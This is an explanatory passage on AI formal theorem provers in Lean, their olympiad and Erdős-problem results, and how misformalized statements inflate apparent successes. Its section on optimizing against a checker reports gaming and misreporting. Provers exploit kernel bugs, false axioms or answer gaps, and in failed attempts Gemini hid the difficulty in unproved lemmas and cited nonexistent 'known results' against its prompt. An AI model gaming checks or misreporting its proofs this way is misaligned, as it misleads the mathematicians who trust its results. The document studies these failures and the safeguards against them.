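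The table shows how much the extra computation helped on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. People wrote all the formal statements.

| Computation per problem | Share of olympiad problems solved | Share of Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
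| 50 TPU-days of further training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of further training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof solved about ten percentage points more of the olympiad problems when it searched 360 times longer, and further training added another fifteen points. With the largest compute budget, it solved 75.7% of the number theory problems but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

Few laboratories could afford this much computation. *NanoProof* (2026), which presents a small open prover, estimates that AlphaProof used about 302,000 TPU-days in total, including further training on 244 test problems. That is over 10,000 times as much computation as NanoProof used, although NanoProof did not need the translation step because it trained on an existing collection of Lean statements.

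### The 2024 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for the world's best school students. DeepMind froze AlphaProof's main training before the organizers released the 2024 problems. AlphaProof then proved problems 1, 2 and 6, two in algebra and one in number theory. Each took two to three days of further training, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems. Only five contestants solved problem 6. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

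Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports four full solutions, worth 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem 19 seconds after receiving a formal version of it. That solution, worth seven points, was not a Lean proof. At the time, Mathlib had so little olympiad-style geometry that many such problems could hardly be stated in Lean.

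Human experts translated the problems from English into formal statements for AlphaProof by hand as soon as the problems came out. DeepMind had consulted the judges beforehand, and they cared mainly about whether the system could solve formal problems, not whether it could do the translation. Some of the translation was hard, and the experts' first attempts at problem 5 failed for a whole day. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator got problems 1, 2 and 6 right. AlphaProof could therefore have solved the same three problems without human translators, but someone would still have had to establish that those three translations were correct.

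Problems that ask for an answer needed another step, because a theorem in Lean has to state its answer before anyone can prove it. Problem 1, for example, asked for all real numbers *α* such that ⌊*α*⌋ + ⌊2*α*⌋ + … + ⌊*nα*⌋ is a multiple of *n* for every positive integer *n*, where ⌊*x*⌋ means *x* rounded down. The answer is the even integers. The experts left the answer blank in the Lean statement, and Gemini, with access to a programming language for experiments, proposed 500 candidates per problem. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6. The right answer was among the candidates every time, and AlphaProof went on to prove it.

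An answer gap also lets a prover succeed without solving the problem. Lin and colleagues use the example "find all real *x* such that *x*² = 4". A prover can answer with the set of all real *x* such that *x*² = 4. This is correct, and Lean will accept a proof of it, because it says only that a set equals itself. The kernel does not check whether an answer is informative. In 2024 the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked AlphaProof's solutions by the olympiad's official rules and gave each one full points, so people had checked that the answers were genuine.

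### From special-purpose provers to general models

A year later, at the 2025 olympiad, Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover wrote their proofs in Lean, while DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level with answers in ordinary language. Nobody had to translate the problems into formal statements for Gemini Deep Think, but people have to check its answers. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* gives this need for human checking as the main difference between the two kinds of system. Open research problems lack the experienced markers and known solutions that an olympiad has.

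People soon combined the two. In January 2026 Aristotle proved number 728 on a list of problems by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first of these problems that an AI system had solved on its own with no earlier solution in the literature. GPT-5.2 Pro, a general language model, first produced the argument in ordinary language. Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof, and Boris Alexeev then ran Aristotle on that proof to simplify it. The result was hard to read, so the write-up gives a more readable version, written with ChatGPT's help.

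*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's next system, AlphaProof Nexus, in which the general model directs the proof search. A user supplies a Lean file that contains the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof and markers around the parts the system may change. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, Lean compiles it, and any error message goes back to Gemini for the next edit. If `sorry` remains at the end of a session, Gemini adds a comment to the file summarizing the session's findings, and a new session starts from that file. The full version can also send smaller goals to AlphaProof. It keeps a shared pool of unfinished proofs, which a cheaper model ranks using a chess-style rating system.

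Erdős problem 125 shows the division of labour. Let *A* be the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and *B* the numbers that do so in base 4. Add every member of *A* to every member of *B*. The problem asks whether the sums have positive lower density, meaning that for all large *N* they make up at least some fixed share of the numbers up to *N*. In simplified form, the file contained

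```
theorem target : answer(default) ↔ 0 < (A + B).lowerDensity := by
  sorry
```

Gemini had to replace `default` as well as `sorry`. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe a run on a question that had been open since 1996. Gemini gave `False` as the answer and divided the proof into four lemmas, three of which AlphaProof proved. Gemini then split the fourth into smaller steps, using the fact that some powers of 3 lie very close to powers of 4, and AlphaProof proved those too.

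The system solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it tried, and each solution cost a few hundred dollars. The nine are formal statements from seven numbered problems, two of which contributed two parts each. Two of the nine are variants of the listed problem, but both parts of problem 12 had been open for 56 years. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Gemini had translated these, and the system had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence before it attempted a conjecture. People then reviewed the statements and checked that nobody had proved them before, and the 44 are the proofs that passed this review.

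Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested simpler versions of the system on the nine solved problems. The most basic, Gemini and Lean in a loop, solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest. Neither AlphaProof alone, without its further training, nor the basic loop with smaller Gemini models solved any. Because the test covered only problems the full system had already solved, it can't show which version would do better on the other 344. But it suggests that a strong general model can now do most of what once required a special-purpose prover and 80 million training statements.

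General models still fail on most hard open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models the same 68 conjectures to prove or disprove in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. Bloom picked the problems for interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open in August 2026, so this is a harder test than the one given to AlphaProof Nexus. It is also a fairer measure than a list of announced successes, which leaves out the problems that models tried and failed to solve.

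### What optimizing against a checker does

All these systems count any file that passes Lean's checks as a success, whether or not the mathematics is good. AlphaProof also learns from these successes.

Suppose a bug in Lean allowed one peculiar tactic to close any goal. A person might never type it, but AlphaProof tries so many tactics that it could find it by chance. The resulting proof would enter the training data, and the network would start to suggest the tactic in other positions, where it would also work. Because AlphaProof loses a point for each step, a one-step proof using the bug would also score higher than any longer, valid proof. Training would reinforce the tactic simply because it worked, so the network could learn to exploit the bug without understanding it or intending to cheat.

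DeepMind had to guard against something close to this, because its own training environment contained false axioms. One of them let AlphaProof switch from proving a statement to disproving it:

```
internal_true_if_false : (α → False) → α
```

For any *α*, this axiom turns a proof that *α* is false into a proof of *α*. Since `False` is trivially false, the axiom gives a proof of `False`, from which everything follows. Another axiom temporarily closed some goals while the search worked on others. DeepMind made both axioms private so that AlphaProof's tactics could not easily refer to them. A final check also ran each finished proof through ordinary Lean and confirmed that it used only the three standard axioms. This check would catch a proof that relied on a false axiom, but not one that exploited a kernel bug or proved the wrong statement.

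A prover can learn during training to exploit the restated answer. Lin and colleagues warn that this leads to reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing the task. They prevented it in their own prover by allowing new answers only where all the proposed ones were whole numbers or decimals. They also wanted the prover to expose bad translations, so they gave a higher reward when a single proof worked for two different answers. But a prover could earn that reward by listing 2 and 2.00 as different answers, so they had to add a test for equal numbers.

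The pressure does not depend on training. AlphaProof Nexus did not retrain Gemini on its problems, but it kept generating new attempts until one passed or the budget ran out. In many of the failed attempts, Gemini moved the problem's entire difficulty into one lemma and left that lemma unproved, even though the prompt prohibited this. Other attempts relied on lemmas that Gemini called known results but that did not exist. None of these attempts passed, because each of these lemmas still contained a `sorry`, and a program called SafeVerify compared every finished proof with the original theorem and checked for added axioms.

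SafeVerify does not check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, so a mismatch there is the easiest gap to exploit. AlphaProof Nexus first settled problem 125 and part of problem 741 for an unintended notion of density, then solved them again after people corrected the wording. It also proved a version of a problem by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. *h1* (2026) reports that a newer prover obtained eight results on open conjectures, two of them only after the statement was corrected.

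Misstated conjectures turn up more often among solved problems than among all problems, because they are often much easier than the real ones. In a made-up example, 95 of 100 formal statements of open problems are faithful, and a prover can settle 2% of the faithful ones and half of the others. On average it will return about two proofs of real conjectures and two or three proofs of misstated ones. More than half of its apparent successes would not prove the real conjecture, although 95% of the statements were faithful and the kernel made no mistake. DeepMind had experts compare the formal statement with the original conjecture after each of the nine Erdős solutions, when an error is most likely to matter.

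## How a formal statement can differ from the intended claim

No kernel could have compared DeepMind's nine Erdős solutions with the original conjectures, as the experts did, because a kernel's input does not include the English statement. Authors usually write that statement in a comment above the theorem, but Lean does not pass comments to the kernel. If someone replaced the comment above the theorem about even numbers with the Riemann Hypothesis, the kernel would still accept the proof.

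A more rigorous kernel would not detect a mismatch between the formal statement and the English sentence. To do that, a program would need a precise account of what the English sentence means, and the formal statement is supposed to be that account.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a public collection of 7,559 formal statements maintained by Google DeepMind, and sorts misformalizations by where the error enters. In a translation error, the English is accurate and explicit, but the translator formalized it incorrectly. An underspecified problem has accurate English that leaves out details, such as trivial cases that mathematicians exclude without saying so. In a source error, the English itself is not what its author meant. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in the collection, at least 83% of which were translation errors. The share of source errors is probably higher among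 all misformalizations than among the fixed ones, because noticing a source error takes knowledge of the subject.

### The common errors

Many documented examples come from benchmarks, the problem sets that developers use to score AI provers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) collects most of the benchmark examples below.

The simplest error is to leave out a hypothesis, as in Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which lacks the condition that the numbers are positive:

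```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem, stated over natural numbers that include 0, needs the extra hypotheses `0 < a` and `0 < b` because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. A competition problem in the benchmark CombiBench also lacked a necessary hypothesis. Contestants join every two of 997 points in the plane, colour the midpoint of each segment red, and have to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version did not require the points to be different, so the claim was false: if all 997 coincide, there is only one red point. That version also counted each point as the midpoint of itself, which adds red points and would have made the problem slightly easier if the points had been different.

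Hypotheses can also be contradictory. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem can then be proved without the intended mathematics. One problem in the FormalMATH benchmark concerns a sequence in which, for every positive *n*, the terms *a_d* over all divisors *d* of *n* add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that *n* divides *a_n*. The Lean version assumes the property for every natural number, including 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so for *n* = 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies 0 = 1, so no sequence satisfies it and the theorem is vacuously true.

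An early formal version of another CombiBench problem failed in a similar way. The problem concerns an infinite periodic word whose smallest period is *N*. The translator expressed "smallest" by requiring that no number below *N* be a period. But shifting a word by 0 letters leaves it unchanged, so 0 always counts as a period and no word meets the requirement.

The order of quantifiers matters too. The statement `∀ n, ∃ m, n < m` means that every number has a larger one, which is true. With the quantifiers swapped, `∃ m, ∀ n, n < m` means that one number is larger than all of them, which is false. The consequences are less obvious inside a definition. A function *f* is continuous at *a* if for every *ε* > 0 there is a *δ* > 0 such that |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*a*)| < *ε* whenever |*x* − *a*| < *δ*. If a translator puts *δ* first, a single *δ* has to work for every *ε*, however small. That forces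 *f*(*x*) to equal *f*(*a*) for all *x* within *δ* of *a*. A theorem that assumed this version of continuity would apply only to functions that are constant near *a*.

A translator can also weaken the conclusion. Problem 6 of the 1983 olympiad asks contestants to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when the two sides of the inequality are equal. In several versions of the benchmark miniF2F, the Lean statement contains only the inequality. Questions with a yes-or-no answer can lose their content entirely. *Sage* (2026) gives the example of a translator who doesn't know whether a number with some property *P* exists, and so writes both possibilities into the theorem:

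```
theorem target : (∃ n : ℤ, P n) ∨ ¬ (∃ n : ℤ, P n) :=
  Classical.em _
```

The one-line proof is the law of excluded middle. It works for every property *P* and does not reveal which answer is correct.

Some errors come from conventions in Lean and its library. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so subtraction of natural numbers returns 0 when the true result would be negative (1 − 2 = 0), and division by zero also returns 0. This causes no contradiction, because the library's theorems include conditions such as "*x* is not 0" where necessary. A translator who forgets such a condition states a different theorem. For example, "some real number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics but true in Lean, with *x* = 0.

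Subtraction caused a more serious error in another FormalMATH problem, which compares the set *M* of numbers *a*² + 1 with the set *N* of numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. Since *b*² − 4*b* + 5 = (*b* − 2)² + 1, the set *N* is {1, 2, 5, 10, …} and *M* is {2, 5, 10, …}, so *N* contains *M* and one extra number. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so for *b* = 1, 2 and 3 it computes *b*² − 4*b* as 0 and the whole expression as 5. This makes *N* the set {5, 10, 17, …}. *M* then contains *N* and one extra number, so the formal statement is false.

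Finally, a definition may mean something different from what its name suggests. Mathlib's general notion `Prime`, applied to the integers, includes negative numbers such as −3. If a translator used it to state Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, the statement would allow 8 = 11 + (−3). The line stating the theorem would look correct, but the conjecture would be weaker because differences of two ordinary primes would also count.

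### False statements and easy ones

Most theorems have the form "if these hypotheses hold, then this conclusion holds". Removing a hypothesis or strengthening the conclusion makes the theorem harder to prove and possibly false. Adding a hypothesis or weakening the conclusion makes it easier. A missing hypothesis therefore makes a statement harder, as the example of the 997 points from Ammanamanchi and colleagues shows, although they group missing hypotheses with the errors that make a statement easier. That grouping is correct for a missing part of the conclusion. The same mistake can make a theorem easier or harder depending on where it occurs. For example, the faulty definition of continuity makes a theorem easier if continuity is assumed and harder if it has to be proved.

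If an error in formalization makes the statement false, a prover that attempts it fails. This wastes computing time but doesn't mislead anyone about what was proved. The error is often found when someone asks why the problem is so hard or a prover finds a counterexample. If the error instead makes the statement easier than the intended claim, a prover can find a valid proof. The code compiles, and Comparator and every independent kernel accept the proof, because the formal statement is a theorem.

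A prover can find such a proof by chance, just as it might find a bug in Lean, because deriving a contradiction from the assumptions is a standard technique in mathematics. In the CombiBench problem about words, Lean's simplification tactic `simp` proves that 0 is a period, and the theorem follows immediately. The intended proof needs an argument about words, so a search that tries both approaches will finish the shorter proof first.

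If a system is also allowed to prove a statement's negation, disproving a false formal statement can look like a success. A system that disproved the version of Fermat's Last Theorem above would have a valid Lean proof that the formal statement is false, and a careless reader might mistake this for a result about the real theorem. Automated provers regularly attempt both proofs and disproofs across the *Formal Conjectures* collection. When people inspect the results by hand, they mostly find misformalizations.

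### How common the errors are

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, reviewed all 488 problems in miniF2F, which come mainly from school competitions. More than half had a discrepancy between the English and the Lean, and the team corrected over 300 Lean statements. Only 16 of the Lean statements were impossible to prove, for reasons such as a missing bracket or the wrong Mathlib function. The reviewers classed 88 others as simplified and 81 as "excessively simplified", meaning that the goal had changed significantly. These statements typically omitted part of the problem, added a helpful assumption, or restricted the problem to non-negative numbers. Errors that made a problem easier outnumbered those that made it impossible by about ten to one. Earlier repairs may explain some of the imbalance, since users are more likely to report a problem that no prover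 can solve than one that every prover can.

The team then tested five provers on the original and corrected versions of the benchmark's test half, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Prover | Original | Corrected | Competition version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
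| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

The competition version restores the original wording, which makes the task harder because a prover may also have to find the answer or choose among several options. The middle column therefore gives a better idea of the errors' effect, which was between 5 and 10 percentage points. The oversimplified problems account for much of the difference. Of the 45 in the test half, Goedel-V2 solved 42 before correction and 36 afterwards, and the oldest of the five provers went from 21 to 10. Goedel-V2 also gained 8 solutions among the 13 test problems that had been impossible before correction. The reviewers suspect that some translation models had seen the original benchmark during training. If the provers had too, unfamiliar wording might explain part of their lower scores.

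The errors mattered more when an AI system had to start from the English. The best combination of a translation model and a prover produced proofs that Lean accepted for 77.5% of the original test problems. When Ospanov and colleagues gave no credit for excessively simplified problems, as olympiad markers would, the score fell to 49.2%. On the corrected benchmark, the corresponding scores were 74.2% and 69.7%.

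The review also casts doubt on published accuracy figures for translation models. Developers had reported about 97% accuracy for the model Herald, using another language model as the judge. In the reviewers' own test, which allowed Herald up to 128 attempts per problem, a language model judged 97.5% of its translations correct, but Lean experts accepted only 62.7%. When a different translator, Kimina, had only one attempt, the AI judge was too strict, approving 58.6% of translations while the experts approved 88.1%.

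Ammanamanchi and colleagues covered more benchmarks with less human reading. They wrote Lean programs that look for risky patterns in a statement, such as division or natural-number subtraction, and then try to prove each one harmless, for example by showing that a denominator cannot be zero. The programs report any pattern they cannot prove harmless. They produced 4,833 findings across 13 releases of five benchmarks, which contained 10,318 statements. These included 1,518 findings of possible division by zero and 796 of natural-number subtraction.

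These findings do not show that nearly half of all benchmark problems are faulty, because the releases overlap heavily, one statement can produce several findings, and many of the findings are false alarms. A more reliable number is the 398 findings for which the programs could certify a fault, for example with a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other. About half of these seem to come from the use of axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench, where the programs found 199 cases. In FormalMATH, the largest benchmark, the programs certified 141 faults in 5,560 problems, or about 2.5%.

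This is a lower bound, and probably a very low one. The programs certified at most 13 faults in any release of miniF2F, although human reviewers found discrepancies in more than half of the benchmark's problems. If the formal version of an olympiad problem omits the question about equality, it is still a valid theorem, so a program that reads only the Lean code can't detect the omission. The programs also certified eight faults in each of the two corrected versions of miniF2F and listed three counterexamples for each version. Ospanov and colleagues say they have a formal proof of every corrected problem. A statement can't have both a proof and a counterexample, so either one team made a mistake or the two teams examined different releases.

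Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for errors of meaning by giving language models the English and Lean versions of each problem together. On 92 already labeled problems, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. They also repaired 20 problems with certified faults and tested two small provers on them. Neither prover had solved any of the original versions, which were impossible, but after the repairs one solved three and the other solved two. Twenty problems are too few to estimate how much such faults lower scores in general, but the direction of the effect agrees with the miniF2F review. Impossible problems lower a benchmark's total score and overly easy ones raise it, so when a benchmark contains both, the errors partly cancel and neither kind can be detected from the total.

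### Erdős problems that were easier than intended

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Harmonic's prover Aristotle to solve problem 124 on the Erdős list. The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers, called bases, that are all at least 3. The fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For each base *d*, the powers 1, *d*, *d*², and so on can each be used at most once. Can every sufficiently large number be written as a sum of such powers?

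The answer is yes, and the proof is short:

1. List the powers of all the bases together in increasing order, with a separate 1 for each base. Let *x* be the next power on the list, and let *S* be the sum of all the powers before it.
2. For each base *d*, the powers already used are 1, *d*, …, *d*ᵉ⁻¹ for some *e*. Their sum is (*d*ᵉ − 1)/(*d* − 1). The first unused power, *d*ᵉ, is at least *x*, so this sum is at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1).
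3. Adding these sums for all the bases gives *S* ≥ *x* − 1, because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1.
4. If the earlier powers can make every number from 0 to *S*, then including *x* makes every number from *x* to *S* + *x* as well. Since *x* is at most *S* + 1, there is no gap. The list starts with 1, so by induction every positive number is such a sum.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* attributes a harder version of the problem to Burr, Erdös and colleagues (1996), in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*. In that version, one chooses a number *k* of at least 1 and may use only the powers from *d*ᵏ upwards. The bases must also have no common factor, because if they were all multiples of 3, for example, every sum would be a multiple of 3. The short proof fails at its first step because the smallest available power is at least 3, so no sum can equal 1 or 2. The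 Lean file now contains the two versions as separate theorems, with the easy one credited to Aristotle and the harder one listed as a conjecture.

Soon after the announcement, Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, replied within hours in the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). He wrote that Aristotle had correctly proved a question Erdős asked in two little-known problem collections in 1997, but that the original paper asked a harder one. He added, as pure speculation, that Erdős may have meant the harder version in 1997 too and written it down wrongly.

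Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case as a misformalization that went undetected until an AI system found a trivial proof. Bloom's account suggests that the Lean statement essentially matched Erdős's published words, in which case any mistake was in the source. *Formal Conjectures* reports that a translation error added an unintended hypothesis to the first Lean version, but Aristotle's proof did not use it. Aristotle proved a theorem that had no published proof, but did not address the harder problem.

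Problem 480 is a clearer case of a bad translation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the Lean statement required *m* ≠ 0 instead of *n* ≠ 0, so it allowed *n* to be 0. According to the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof that relied on this error. Baez raised the case because Harmonic's website claimed that Aristotle had solved "multiple open Erdos problems", and he took 480 to be one of them.

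### When the source is ambiguous or wrong

Erdős posed many problems in lectures, letters and short notes, and some of them are unclear. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. A translator has to choose one meaning for an unclear problem, and a prover may then settle only that version.

Problem 728 concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* for which *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of all the numbers from 1 to *n*. Roughly, the question is whether *a* + *b* can exceed *n* by more than a constant times log *n*, with *a* and *b* both at least some fixed fraction of *n*. Without further conditions, *a* = *b* = *n* is a trivial answer, because the two products are then identical and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by *n*. It seems unlikely that Erdős meant this. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* acknowledges that the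 wording on the website was vague at the time and that Erdős's intended meaning was unclear. The Lean statement associated with the solution adds an upper limit, so that *a* + *b* − *n* must lie between two constant multiples of log *n*. This rules out the trivial answer for large *n* and leaves a real problem, but people had to decide that this was the right problem.

A single word can have several reasonable meanings. Part of problem 741, one of the seven on which AlphaProof Nexus succeeded, concerns the "density" of a set of numbers. If the share of the numbers up to *N* that belong to the set approaches a limit as *N* grows, that limit is the set's exact density. Otherwise the set has no exact density, but it still has an upper density and a lower density, which are the highest and lowest values that the share keeps approaching. Adamczewski and Bloom report that AlphaProof Nexus disproved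 the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. They say the version for lower density is still open, although the website marks the problem as solved.

They count four of the seven problems as unambiguously resolved. The other three are problem 741, problem 12, where the system settled two of three parts, and problem 138, where it proved a variant that Erdős had also posed. Problems 12 and 138 are still open. Both "nine Erdős statements" and "four Erdős problems" accurately describe this work.

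Sometimes a formal statement is wrong because its source is wrong. ProverBench includes a textbook problem about the integer solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*. The English text gives the solutions by the formula *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. For *n* = 1 this means *x* = 2, *u* = 1 and *y* = 5, but then the left side of the equation is 28 and the right side is 40. The correct formula is *u* + *x*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, which gives *x* = 1, *u* = 2 and *y* = 4, and both sides are 16. The Lean version copies the wrong formula and also omits the condition *u* = *y* − 2*x*, so *u* can be any integer. Restoring that condition would make the translation more faithful, but the theorem would still be false.

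Translating a problem into Lean can also expose gaps in the original. Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial *f* of degree *k* takes infinitely many values *f*(*n*) that are "(*k* − 2)-power-free", meaning not divisible by the (*k* − 2)th power of any prime. For some polynomials, one such prime power divides every value, so the answer is trivially no. Several attempts to write the problem in Lean led to three extra conditions: *k* is greater than 3, *k* is not a power of two, and no (*k* − 2)th power of a prime divides every value of *f*.

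## How to test whether a formal statement is faithful

The errors described in the last section were all in statements and definitions, so a person can look for them without reading any of the proof. Even in a project with millions of lines, that may leave only a page to read.

### Finding what to read

A reader who wants to know what a Lean theorem states can take four steps.

1. Find the theorem that is meant to be the main result and copy out its statement without the proof.
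2. List every definition the statement uses, then every definition that those use, and so on.
3. Mark the definitions that come from Mathlib or another library that experts have reviewed.
4. Read the statement and the unmarked definitions, and compare them with the informal claim.

Sometimes the first step turns up a problem. In a post on Xena, Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only "with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

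The second step is mechanical, because Lean's `#print` command displays any definition by name. The list has to include the definitions of symbols such as `+` and `<`. A file that introduces its own kind of number also defines what these symbols mean for those numbers, and the theorem's meaning depends on those definitions. Lemmas that appear only in the proof can stay off the list, since they don't affect what the theorem states.

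A mark in the third step means the reader can trust the definition, but they still have to know what it means. Mathlib defines both `Prime` and subtraction of natural numbers correctly. The translators in the last section made mistakes because they expected these definitions to mean something else.

### Reading Mathlib's Riemann Hypothesis

When the complex number *s* has real part greater than 1, the series 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … converges, and its sum is the Riemann zeta function. Bernhard Riemann showed in 1859 how to extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann Hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

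Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* quotes Mathlib's version, which fits in a few lines. Here the comments after `--` put each part into words:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ),                         -- for every complex number s,
    riemannZeta s = 0 →              -- if s is a zero of zeta
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →   -- and s is not −2, −4, −6, …
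    s ≠ 1 →                          -- and s is not 1,
    s.re = 1 / 2                     -- then the real part of s is 1/2
```

Each arrow separates a hypothesis from what follows it.

| Code | A careless version |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | With real numbers instead, the statement is easy to prove, because zeta has no real zeros except the trivial ones |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | With zeta defined by the series alone, the statement is false, because Lean gives a divergent series the sum 0 and 1/4 becomes a zero |
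| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | Without this condition, the statement is false, because −2 is a zero and its real part is −2 |
| `s ≠ 1` | Without this condition, the statement depends on an arbitrary value |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | If Lean read 1 / 2 as division of natural numbers, which rounds down, the result would be 0 |

The version with real numbers is the most dangerous of these, because a prover could establish it with a short classical argument. Some differences are harmless. For example, if the third row had `-2 * n`, the condition would also exclude *s* = 0, but zeta is −1/2 there, so the statement would still cover the same zeros.

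The only specialised name in the definition is `riemannZeta`. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing Zeta and L-Functions in Lean*, describe how Mathlib constructs it. The construction begins with a function Λ₀(*s*), given by an integral that is finite for every *s*. It then sets

Λ(*s*) = Λ₀(*s*) − 1/*s* − 1/(1 − *s*)

and finally multiplies Λ(*s*) by π^(*s*/2) and divides by the gamma function at *s*/2, with a correction at *s* = 0.

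Few readers would recognise the zeta function in this, but they can rely on two theorems in Mathlib instead. One is that `riemannZeta s` equals the series whenever the real part of *s* is greater than 1. The other is that the function is differentiable at every complex number except 1. By a standard result of complex analysis, these two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1. Because the kernel has checked the proofs of both theorems, a reader who understands what they state knows that `riemannZeta` is the right function without following the integral.

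Zeta has no value at the remaining point, *s* = 1, but a Lean function has to return something there. Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function* notes that the construction "assigns some values" at such points. David Loeffler left out the condition `s ≠ 1` when he first announced a Lean version of the Riemann Hypothesis. Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed the gap in a discussion that followed a Twitter post. If the arbitrary value at 1 had been 0, 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the statement would have been trivially false.

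Nobody had chosen the value or knew what it was. It came from the formula for Λ, where Lean computes 1/(1 − 1) as 0. Loeffler and Stoll found, after a "lengthy and quite delicate computation", that it is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. So the first version was equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis after all, but only by luck. They warn that an AI system could exploit such an oversight in an unimportant corner case, and that mathematicians might then believe the system had settled the real conjecture.

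### Tests that Lean can check

Proving expected consequences is a good way to test any definition. For example, Mathlib includes a proof of Euler's formula ζ(2) = π²/6, which most wrong definitions of zeta would not satisfy. If no short list of properties determines a definition, one can at least prove known special cases. AlphaProof Nexus did this for its conjectures about integer sequences, using the first few terms. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on the same conjectures, rates their risk of misformalization as relatively low to begin with, because they mostly involve integers and elementary operations.

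Special cases can miss an error if they are too ordinary. Someone who tested `Prime` on the integers 2, 3, 4 and 5 would get the expected answers and not discover that −3 also counts as prime. Zero, negative numbers, empty sets and other extremes make better tests.

A formal theorem statement can also be tested by deriving known consequences from it. A correct formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem should immediately give the case *n* = 3. If a well-known consequence does not follow, the formal statement may be too weak. For example, the miniF2F version of the triangle problem omits the condition for equality. But a false statement passes every test of this kind, since anything follows from it.

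For a theorem with hypotheses, one should also prove that something satisfies them. The FormalMATH problem about divisors assumes a sequence with a certain property, so the test is to prove that such a sequence exists:

```
example : ∃ a : ℕ → ℤ, ∀ n : ℕ,
    ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n := by
  sorry
```

Nobody can replace this `sorry` with a proof, because *n* = 0 would require 0 = 1. If the property only has to hold for positive *n*, the sequence that starts 2, 2, 6, 12, … at *n* = 1 satisfies it.

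An example that satisfies the hypotheses shows that they don't contradict each other, but they may still be too restrictive. For instance, constant functions satisfy the faulty definition of continuity from the last section, but *f*(*x*) = *x* does not, even though it is continuous. A typical example is therefore a better test than the simplest one.

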